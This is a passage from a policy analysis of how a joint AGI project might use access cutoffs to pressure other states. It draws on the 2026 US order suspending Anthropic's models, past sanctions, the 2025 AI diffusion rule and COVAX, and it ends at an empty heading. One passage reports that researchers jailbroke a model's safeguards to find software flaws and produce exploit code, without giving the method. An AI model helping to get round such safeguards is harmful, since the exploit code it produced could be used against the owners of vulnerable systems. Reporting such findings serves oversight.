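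Jurisdiction would depend on who ran the project and where. US export controls generally follow the technology and the company, as Yasmine Abdillahi points out in an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. An American order could therefore reach an American company's servers in Nairobi, so Forethought's rule that half of the computing power must be outside the United States might not prevent Washington from closing the hub on its own. Data centers abroad would protect outsiders only if the people running them could lawfully refuse such an order and had a working copy of the weights.

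The United States also has the necessary domestic institutions, and used them against a private company in June 2026. A consortium based there would face the same laws unless its treaty exempted it.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees and other foreigners living in the United States. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

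Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way round Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and used it to make the model identify software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

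Anthropic objected that less capable models could do the same, and that recalling a product over such a narrow finding would set a standard that would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the code, and that government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. Both claims come from the company's own account, and it had a commercial reason to play the problem down.

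On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when its foreign partners could use Mythos again.

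The United States asked nothing of any foreign government in return for access, so the case is better evidence that it can cut other countries off than that it would do so to coerce them. Any concessions came from Anthropic, which trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for testing and help with research. Anthropic does not describe these promises as a condition for lifting the order. The company had already fallen out with the Defense Department over military uses of its models and, according to Bove, who cites Politico, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. It is unclear whether the order was also meant to discipline the company. Either way, foreign users lost access because of a dispute that did not involve their governments.

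Those governments had little success in changing the decision. Britain asked the White House for an exemption and heard that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), which does not identify its source. The European Commission also opened talks with the White House. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). India had joined Anthropic's cyber-defense programme only weeks earlier. An Indian official said the government would raise the matter through diplomatic channels (Das and Aryan, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, 2026). African governments learned of the order from the news, as Abdillahi notes,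 and got access back when everyone else did.

### Cutoffs that came with demands, and some that did not

To make Iran limit its nuclear program, the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect about 30 Iranian banks in 2012, while members of the US Congress threatened the organization with sanctions. Iran accepted an interim agreement in 2013 and a full one in 2015, and its banks rejoined SWIFT in 2016. The pressure seems to have worked, but an oil embargo and American financial sanctions were also hurting Iran, so it is hard to tell how much the loss of SWIFT contributed.

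President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and demanded far more, including an end to uranium enrichment and to Iran's support for armed groups. European governments opposed him, and an EU law forbade European companies to comply with the American sanctions. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway. This time Iran did not give in, and from 2019 it broke the agreement's limits on enrichment.

The US restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei look more like an attempt to weaken a competitor. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department required American firms to get a license before selling to Huawei. A year later it extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made with American tools, and Taiwan's TSMC stopped supplying the company. Washington never set terms for lifting the restrictions, although Trump suggested that a trade deal might cover Huawei. The company's revenue fell by 29 percent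 in 2021. In 2023 it launched a phone with an advanced chip made in China, and by 2024 its revenue was almost back to the 2020 level. The controls seriously damaged Huawei for several years, but there is little sign that they changed Chinese policy.

Private companies have also made such decisions, though accounts of them often conflict. Gupta describes how Ukrainian sea drones approaching Russian ships in Crimea in 2022 lost their satellite connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk, who controls the Starlink satellite network, had declined to activate it in the area. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink turned off, then accepted Musk's account that the service had never been active there. Musk demanded nothing from Ukraine's government, but his decision helped prevent the attack.

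In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine refused a deal on its minerals. Musk denied the report. Ukraine signed a minerals deal two months later, but it had several other reasons to do so.

A clearer example came that March. After a public argument between Trump and President Zelensky, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, blocked its access to a government service that supplied commercial satellite images, and paused arms deliveries. It wanted Ukraine to move towards peace talks. Ukraine was a friendly state and could not replace what it had lost. Within about a week, it accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington resumed the support the same day.

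The International Criminal Court resisted similar pressure. In February 2025, after its judges had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, Trump sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The US government wanted the court to drop its cases against Americans and Israelis. The Associated Press reported that Khan lost his Microsoft email account after the sanctions. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court but acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected. It remains unclear who disconnected the official. The judges kept the warrants in force, and the court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a European product.

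In 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the American company Planet Labs began releasing satellite images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone only case by case. Gupta reports that the White House requested the restriction and that it was indefinite. The company asked nothing of the governments and journalists who used its images, and they could look for other suppliers, including European and Chinese ones.

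Powerful states therefore cut off access to technology regularly, but many cutoffs are meant to deny the target a capability and offer it no bargain. These are also famous cases, so we can't tell from them how often states that could coerce others do so.

### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to measure how often sanctions succeed. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. In the 2007 edition, 34 percent of 204 episodes since the First World War were successes. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when they sought modest changes, but less than a third of the time when they had larger aims, such as changing a government or stopping a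 military campaign.

The political scientist Robert Pape thought these figures were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases. He judged that force or the threat of it had decided 18 of them, that the target had made no clear concession in 8, that 6 were ordinary trade disputes, and that 3 were too uncertain to count. That left 5 successes, or about 4 percent of the 115 cases. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that sanctions can contribute to a result even when force does too.

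Both figures probably understate how well the threat of an AI cutoff would work. Most countries under sanctions can find other buyers and sellers, but a monopoly's customers have no other supplier. Threats that work immediately also tend to be missing from lists of sanctions, because the sender never has to carry them out. Daniel Drezner, who studied American economic threats, found that targets often made concessions before any sanctions began. The data would also omit a foreign minister who abstained at the UN because she feared a cutoff would harm her country's hospitals.

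In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner also argued that allies concede more than adversaries do, because an adversary expects further conflicts and fears that conceding now will weaken it later, while an ally worries less about this. On this view, a single AGI project would have the most success coercing friendly states such as Japan or Canada, and perhaps the least success with the dangerous states that supporters of a monopoly worry about.

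### Whether cutoffs drive customers away

Cutting off customers gives them a reason to find another supplier. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables and planned to use them against its enemies, and Germany responded by developing wireless. In the 1990s, the United States controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, so American companies sold weaker versions abroad or left foreign markets. Abdillahi argues that these controls collapsed because open-source alternatives were available, European governments acted together and businesses wanted the trade. The EU won better terms for its own members, and African countries benefited only later.

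But wanting an alternative is often not enough. After SWIFT suspended Iranian banks in 2018, Britain, France and Germany set up a separate channel for trade with Iran. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023. European companies did not want to risk their access to the much larger American market.

The June directive produced similar plans. India started work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, according to Kumar in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, urged quick adoption of measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology (China Daily, 2026). The cutoff did not cause all of this activity, since the Commission had published its package of measures nine days before it, on 3 June, according to DigiconAsia.

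European researchers disagreed about whether Europe could end its dependence on foreign models. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot match models like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to data center investment and backed by credible threats over trade.

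Under a single AGI project, Rieck's remedy would be illegal at the frontier, and fear of losing customers would restrain the project's members mainly before the ban took effect. Outsiders might therefore see several years of good behavior that would be poor evidence of how the project would treat them later.

Lost income would not restrain the members much either. The country of 60 million people that spends $50 a head on API access would pay $3 billion a year. If the United States owned 52 percent of the project, it would lose at most $1.56 billion a year by cutting that country off, or less than $5 per American.

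### Whether several states would coerce less than one

Supporters of a joint project expect its members to restrain one another. SWIFT offers some evidence on this, because it is based in Belgium and serves banks whose governments often disagree. In 2012 the United States and Europe agreed to put pressure on Iran, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. In 2018 they disagreed, but SWIFT still suspended Iranian banks, because it and its members depended on American finance and the United States could have used that to punish them. A vote inside a consortium would be weak protection if the lead state could punish the other members outside it.

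The response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a more encouraging example. The EU disconnected seven Russian banks from SWIFT but at first spared Sberbank and Gazprombank, which handled payments for the gas and oil that European countries were still buying. EU members narrowed the cutoff to protect their own energy supply, so a state outside an AGI project that sold nothing important to the project's members could not expect the same treatment.

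Voting rules would matter as well. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies controlled exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. A member that wanted an exception to the embargo needed everyone's consent, so any one member could block a sale, and having many members made the committee stricter.

The same problem could arise in Forethought's plan, where a two-thirds vote decides which countries are in good standing. If every country started in good standing and could lose it only by a vote, the United States could not remove it with its 52 percent alone. If countries needed a vote to gain good standing, the United States could block any of them by itself. It could also use its ordinary majority to raise prices or hold back a new model, without any vote on a country's standing.

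Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan (2009) found that sanctions imposed by several countries succeeded more often than those imposed by one. Their finding does not show how often groups of states try to coerce others, so a consortium might try less often than the United States would alone but succeed more often when it tried.

Better evidence would come from cases in which one member of a joint body wanted to cut off an outsider for political reasons. Researchers could count how often the other members refused and how often the supply then continued. They would need confidential records, because the most important refusals may never become public. They would also need to compare these cases with similar disputes in which the same government controlled the supply alone.

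A practical test for an actual AGI project would be whether operators in another member state could keep serving a country after the lead state ordered them to stop. Pressure without threats would be harder to detect. Researchers could track outside states' UN votes as they came to depend on the project, and compare them with the votes of states that relied more on open models. If the dependent states began to side with the lead state more often, and nothing else explained the change, that would suggest the project was influencing them.

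## How would access be ranked among states? The 2025 diffusion rule and what followed

An AGI project that did not sell to everyone on the same terms would need some way to rank its customers. The US government designed one in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The regulation, usually called the diffusion rule, sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, two days before companies had to start complying, and the United States has since preferred deals with individual countries.

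### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a license or an exemption to send advanced AI chips to any country. The bureau, the Commerce Department's export control agency, put 18 allies in the top group with the United States: Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. Companies based in these places could generally buy chips without a license once they promised to follow certain conditions.

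The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Officials would normally refuse to license sales to them. The remaining countries were in the middle group, where the rule capped purchases. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts the number of capped countries at about 120. They included India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Kenya and the 17 EU members outside the top group.

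The bureau chose the top group by two tests. A government needed measures to stop chips from reaching hostile countries, and its firms had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the security and diplomatic goals the government shared with Washington. The first test concerned security, but a country could fail the second because of its politics. The rule described no procedure for a country to apply to move up.

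Officials wanted to sell American technology as well as withhold it. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Officials also had reason to control sales to friendly countries, because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips they could not legally import.

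### What Poland could have bought

Poland, a NATO member in the middle group, shows how the rule would have worked. The bureau measured chips by "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so each limit can be roughly converted into a number of H100s.

| Route for chips into Poland | Limit on total processing performance | Equivalent in H100s |
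|---|---|---|
| Small orders, with no license | 26.9 million a year for each buyer | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million for the whole country through 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses after an agreement between governments | Up to 1,580 million for the whole country through 2027 | 100,000 |
| A Polish company with "national validated end user" status | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, for each company | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
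| A company from the top group with "universal validated end user" status | 7 percent of the company's own AI computing power | Depends on the company |

A university in Kraków that wanted 500 chips could have used the small-order exception. It would have certified that it was within its yearly limit, and the seller would have notified the bureau. A cloud company in Warsaw that wanted 20,000 would have needed a license. Officials would normally have granted one until licensed sales used up Poland's cap. After that, they would have refused further applications.

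To double the cap, the Polish government would have had to promise to protect the chips in a way "consistent with U.S. national security interests". The rule did not define this further, so Poland would have had to negotiate what it meant. The list of countries that had given such promises was empty when the bureau published the rule.

The validated routes offered more chips because chips obtained through them did not count towards the national cap, and several companies could use the routes in one country. But a Polish company using one would have had to accept American supervision of much of its business. It would have had to remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by Chinese companies from its supply chain, report Chinese investors, and give the bureau a list of its customers. People who had worked for the Chinese government would have needed an escort in its data center. The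 server rooms could have no windows, and guards would have had to patrol around the clock unless an alarm system could bring a response within 15 minutes. The company might also have had to prove that the chips were still in Poland, for instance by timing signals between them and nearby secure servers.

Under the rule, a Polish company would also have needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, presumably including its own government. Yet Bostrom counts a government's power to seize data centers on its territory as one of the protections outsiders would have.

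An assessor accredited by an American government program would have checked the company's security every year. The bureau could inspect its records and premises, and could revoke its status in one country or worldwide. If either government ended the agreement between them, the company might lose its status even if it had broken no rule. Appeals under American export regulations generally go to the official who heads the bureau, so a Polish company could not have appealed to an independent judge.

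The rule would also have divided the EU's single market. A company headquartered in Berlin could have bought the same chips without a license, but it would have had to promise not to pass them on to a Polish company without American permission. A Polish company could not have avoided the restrictions by opening a subsidiary in Berlin, because the exemption depended on where the parent company was headquartered.

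### The control on model weights

The bureau also controlled unpublished model weights if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Officials would normally refuse to let anyone headquartered outside the top group have such weights. Published weights were exempt. So were the unpublished weights of any model no more capable than the best published one, because a thief would gain little by stealing them.

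The control extended to weights produced abroad on American chips. If a Polish company had trained a closed model above the threshold in Poland, on Nvidia chips, it would have needed American permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. The company could have trained such a model well within Poland's cap, since 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed would take about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

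The rule put no new restrictions on API access. A Polish hospital could have used the best American model over the internet, although its government could not have kept a copy. Forethought's plan would put countries in good standing in a similar position, but with fewer chips than the middle group would have had under the 2025 rule, because the plan reserves the H100 and anything better for members.

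A country in the middle group could have kept increasing its use of AI, but only as fast as the United States allowed. The bureau set the limits for national validated companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing clusters it thought the most advanced models would need. It published limits only up to 2027 and planned to review them annually after that. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, fairly calls this "metered access".

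### Objections and withdrawal

Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected the day the government released the rule, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Polish ministers also protested. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, warned in February that customers in the middle group would doubt whether they could get enough American chips and would turn to China.

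Much of the resentment was about rank. Few countries in the middle group were likely to need 50,000 H100s by 2027, and those that did could get them in other ways. But Poland and the Baltic states had the same status as countries with no American alliance, and the bureau did not explain in the rule why Spain had passed its tests and Portugal had not.

The cap also didn't vary with population. It would have allowed India one H100 for roughly every 29,000 people and Malta one for every 11. India's national program now has more than 38,000 AI chips, so the cap could have seriously constrained it, while Chad would probably never have reached the limit. MacAskill's equity pool avoids part of this problem by dividing half the shares according to population.

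On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Officials argued that the rule would have held back American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025). They promised a replacement but did not say when it would come or what it would contain (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, 2025). Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* suggested that the new policy might become part of tariff negotiations, in which case a country might have had to lower a duty on American cars to get chips.

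### Deals with individual countries

Trump visited the Persian Gulf that week, and two countries from the middle group gained a lot from the trip. He announced a plan for a huge data center complex in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that the United States had provisionally agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with about a fifth going to the Emirati company G42. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those at home and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, also announced large purchases.

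The chips came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025, six months after the visit, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so either allowance would have exceeded the old cap for a whole country. The allowances look less generous next to the diffusion rule's limit for a validated company in the Emirates, which would have been the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027.

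Deals also changed the treatment of countries at the bottom of the ranking. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, an improved version of the H100, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The diffusion rule had not let countries under an arms embargo pay for an exemption. The change must have seemed odd to any state that had accepted strict American security conditions to keep chips away from China.

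Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, models and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support, and federal agencies can help finance them with loans and guarantees. Export controls still apply. The program could help a poor country that could not otherwise afford a data center, but buying everything from one group of companies would make it harder to change suppliers.

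### Pax Silica

The United States has also formed a coalition, Pax Silica, to protect the AI supply chain. VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster, reports that Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025. The State Department described the aim as reducing "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use it to apply pressure.

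On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today prints in full. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The ten countries agreed to protect sensitive technologies, including chips, software and the knowledge needed to make them, as well as infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks. Five proposed working groups would cover topics such as the use of AI in important industries and the security of supply chains. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

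Five of the nine partners (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had been in the middle group in 2025. France and Canada had been in the top group but did not sign. The ranking of American partners had therefore changed considerably in less than two years, and the newcomers had capital, energy, engineers or a large market to offer.

The benefits to the signatories are much less clear. They recognized the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but nobody promised to supply a particular number of chips or any model. They also referred to economic coercion but provided no remedy for a participant coerced by another. A government that signed has a seat in the working groups and perhaps a better claim to sympathy in Washington. When reporters asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry repeated its opposition to closed and exclusive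 groupings in AI.

Lists of partners also differ by subject, and no single published ranking shows where each government stands. In October 2026, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, which includes a pledge to widen researchers' access to AI tools and computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Poland and Indonesia are on the Kyoto list but did not sign in San Francisco, and the reverse is true of India.

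### Models for selected partners

Access to the most capable models has become selective as well. Winter-Levy and his colleagues write that Anthropic offered Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries in 2026. Less than two weeks later, the June directive cut all of them off. The US government also kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, until it lifted the restrictions on both companies. The Carnegie researchers expect that if progress speeds up, American allies will ask for formal access tiers that guarantee access for at least their government agencies.

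Allies are now interested in tiers, whereas in 2025 many governments resented being ranked. A country that has lost access without warning may prefer a modest place on a published list to generous access that can be withdrawn within a fortnight. But the diffusion rule alone would not have protected these allies, because a published ranking for chips is little help if the same government can restrict models under another power. The rule put countries such as Britain and Japan in its top group and left API access unrestricted, yet the June directive stopped API access for every foreigner regardless of rank.

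### Published tiers or separate deals

Separate deals favor states that have something to offer. A state with good alternatives can negotiate better terms, as in the earlier bargaining example, whereas a uniform cap stays the same whatever a state's alternatives are. The Emirates could offer money and electricity for data centers, and got better terms than the basic ones for its old group. Kenya, which had the same cap as the Emirates in January 2025, could not have offered anything comparable in May.

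Deals also let the stronger side bring in unrelated demands. Under the rule, Washington would have had to rewrite a public regulation or openly depart from it to reduce Kenya's cap over a UN vote. In a private negotiation, it could delay a license, and Kenya might never learn why. Such delays are hard to interpret. The Gulf states waited months after their deals, and officials may have been checking security or holding out for more investment.

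Supporters of deals can reply that a rule written for 120 countries will be wrong about many of them. A negotiator who finds that a particular data center is secure can approve it without waiting for officials to reconsider the country's rank. This is an advantage, particularly when chips improve every year and a limit set in 2025 may make no sense by 2027. The diffusion rule tried to allow for this by letting governments and companies negotiate for more chips. The basic cap was fairly automatic, but anything above it also depended on American discretion.

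Although the rule was published, a new president dropped it after four months. The bureau had issued it without first asking for comments and had kept the power to change it. A consortium's treaty could be harder to change. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could not rewrite the published conditions for good standing by itself, but the members' vote on whether a country met them would still be a weak point.

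Most outside states have little to trade, so they would probably be less exposed under published tiers. A rich state might reasonably prefer a deal and accept the greater risk that the other side will reopen it. The two methods can be combined. A project could use a treaty to guarantee every state a minimum amount of computing and API access, with notice and a hearing before any reduction, and let states bargain for more. The minimum would have to be large enough to run a country's essential services, because otherwise a state could keep everything the treaty guaranteed and still be unable to refuse the project's demands.

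## Do promises to share hold under scarcity? The record of COVAX

The project's members could easily guarantee every state a minimum amount of AI while they had capacity to spare. The guarantee would be much harder to keep when their own hospitals and companies were running short. Covid-19 vaccines were similarly scarce in 2021. COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines jointly and share them fairly, had 177 participating countries, but many of the richer ones also bought vaccines on their own, ahead of the scheme, and poor countries waited most of the year for theirs.

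### How COVAX was meant to work

The World Health Organization (WHO) and two health partnerships, Gavi and CEPI, founded COVAX in April 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. A country that ordered from only one company might have ended up with nothing. By pooling their money, countries could back several vaccines and share whichever succeeded. Gavi, which had long paid for vaccines in poorer countries, ran the purchasing. It relied on advance purchase agreements, contracts in which a buyer pays early to reserve doses of a vaccine still in development.

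Richer countries paid for their own doses, and COVAX guaranteed them enough for 20 percent of their people. Donors paid for doses for 92 poorer countries through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* notes that the richer countries could still make their own deals with manufacturers, and that COVAX encouraged them to treat the scheme as insurance. This made joining attractive, but it meant that COVAX would compete with its own participants for the same doses.

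COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. Gavi (2023) divides these into up to 950 million for poorer countries, up to 950 million for self-financing countries, and up to 100 million for refugees and others whom governments might not reach. COVAX chose to cover 20 percent of populations because that would include health workers, older people and other vulnerable groups in most countries. Staff from Gavi and the WHO would use an algorithm to propose who got each batch, based on population, existing coverage and readiness to vaccinate. Twelve independent experts would then check the proposal.

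### Why the doses came late

Many governments had signed contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had the money to sign its own. By the end of 2020 it was clear that many rich countries would have far more doses than they needed, but their orders were still ahead of COVAX's in the queue. COVAX had met its goal of raising $2 billion that year and needed at least another $4.6 billion in 2021.

Some governments also kept vaccines from leaving their countries. In the first half of 2021, the United States used the Defense Production Act to make American manufacturers fill its orders first, so they exported almost no vaccines. The US government even stockpiled AstraZeneca's vaccine, which its regulator had not approved.

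COVAX was relying on the Serum Institute of India for most of its AstraZeneca doses. Gavi and the Gates Foundation had helped arrange for AstraZeneca to transfer its technology there. In April 2021, during a severe wave of infections, India in effect banned vaccine exports, and hundreds of millions of doses meant for COVAX went to Indians. The ban is hard to condemn outright, because keeping the promise to COVAX would also have led to deaths. India was itself one of the 92 poorer countries, and Gavi estimates that vaccination prevented 3.6 million deaths there in 2021. Over 80 percent of those vaccinations used the Serum Institute's product.

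COVAX turned to donations, which made up 60 percent of what it delivered in 2021. *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2022) compared these donations with COVAX's principles, under which donors should ship doses early and predictably and let COVAX send them wherever they were most needed. More than half of the donated doses arrived in the last six weeks of the year. By then Britain had delivered 22 percent of its pledge and the United States 43 percent. According to the WHO's director-general, two-thirds of donated doses had less than three months left before they expired, which gave health ministries little time to organise a campaign.

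Some donors also chose the recipients. *The Lancet* reported that by October 2021 donors had earmarked 75 percent of the doses they gave to COVAX. Until mid-November, all of Spain's donations through COVAX went to Latin America. Paraguay's foreign ministry claimed that China had offered the country vaccines outside COVAX if it broke relations with Taiwan.

Manufacturers caused further delay. American contracts with four companies barred the government from using the doses "unless such use occurs in the United States", so officials had to renegotiate before they could give any away. The European Union took six months or more to agree on terms for donating through COVAX. Nobody outside the companies could see which buyers they were supplying first, and the WHO's Bruce Aylward complained that COVAX would have received its doses much earlier if companies had served buyers in the order they signed.

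COVAX had no way to enforce its donation principles. It had contracts with manufacturers, and its expert panel found that some manufacturers had not delivered what they owed, but de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng know of no lawsuit by COVAX. The EU, by contrast, sued AstraZeneca over late deliveries. COVAX kept praising its suppliers and donors in public, presumably because it needed more from them. An outside state that depended on an AGI project might be just as reluctant to complain.

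### What COVAX delivered, by date

COVAX started quickly, with its first doses reaching a lower-income country 39 days after rich countries began vaccinating. But *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that COVAX had delivered only 38 million doses by the end of March 2021.

| Date | Planned or pledged | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2021 | Up to 100 million doses from COVAX | 38 million |
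| September 2021 | All donations that governments had pledged to COVAX | 16.7 percent of them |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion doses from COVAX | 910 million |

At the end of 2021, 8.5 percent of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with 76 to 78 percent in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. COVAX's total reached 1.9 billion doses a year later.

The two-billion target makes COVAX look worse at helping poorer countries than it was. The donor-funded group received about 820 million of the 910 million doses, close to the 950 million planned for it. The largest shortfall was among self-financing countries, many of which had bought vaccines elsewhere. COVAX also supplied 82 percent of the doses low-income countries received in 2021, so without it they might have had almost none.

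Timing explains much of the difference between these deliveries and the low coverage. Many doses came too late for countries to use them that year, and money for refrigerators, transport and staff also came late. 3ie, a research organisation that supported an independent evaluation, concluded that COVAX's supply was broadly equitable but that vaccination rates were not.

### How many lives were at stake

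*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates the deaths caused by missing the targets. Watson and colleagues modelled how infection spread between age groups in 185 countries and territories, and fitted the model to each one's excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year). When they reran the model with more vaccination, they estimated that about 156,900 fewer people would have died if all the donor-funded countries had fully vaccinated 20 percent of their eligible people by 8 December 2021, and about 599,300 fewer if every country had reached the WHO's target of 40 percent. Gavi and the WHO helped fund the study, although Watson and colleagues report that funders had no role in it.

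*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) examines how deaths would have changed if the same total vaccine supply had been divided differently among 152 countries. In the model, sharing vaccines equally from the start would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Most of that benefit disappeared if rich countries shared only after offering two doses to everyone over 40, because the virus had already spread widely in poorer countries by then. Equal sharing would also have raised deaths in high-income countries by about 22 percent unless they kept restrictions in place for longer, so their governments had a real reason to put their own citizens first.

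The number of lives COVAX saved is harder to establish. Gavi puts it at 857,000 by late 2021 and 2.7 million by the end of 2022. Researchers at Imperial College London extended the model that Watson and colleagues had used (Cullinan, 2023, *COVAX Vaccines Helped Avert 2.7 Million COVID Deaths*). COVAX commissioned this work and Gavi published it in its own white paper, so it deserves less confidence than the peer-reviewed results. Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024* summarises a later study whose estimate for all Covid vaccination worldwide is lower than Gavi's figure for COVAX alone. COVAX very probably saved many lives, but the estimate depends heavily on the model.

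Gavi also reports that COVAX provided 24 percent of the doses received by the donor-funded countries up to late 2021 but accounted for only 13 percent of the deaths that vaccines prevented there. One likely reason for the gap is that many of its doses arrived after the worst waves.

### Patents and know-how

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on Covid products, so that more factories could make them. Drug companies and several rich governments, including Germany's, objected that factories lacked ingredients and expertise more than legal permission, and that companies would invest less in the next vaccine if they expected to lose their rights. The United States supported a waiver for vaccines in May 2021. In June 2022 the WTO agreed on a narrower version, which for five years let developing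 countries authorise vaccine production without the patent owner's consent. It did not require patent owners to teach anyone how to make the vaccines, and by then the world had more doses than it could use.

De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng argue that donations suited the industry because companies could sell doses at full price to rich governments, which then gave them away. Donations also drew attention away from the demand for a waiver. But the companies had a point about expertise. Moderna promised in 2020 not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its methods, and no other company began selling copies of its vaccine soon afterwards. The Serum Institute had AstraZeneca's help as well as its permission, and was producing on a huge scale within months. Its location became a problem when India closed its borders. An African factory with the same help might have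 kept supplying Africa.

### The Pandemic Agreement

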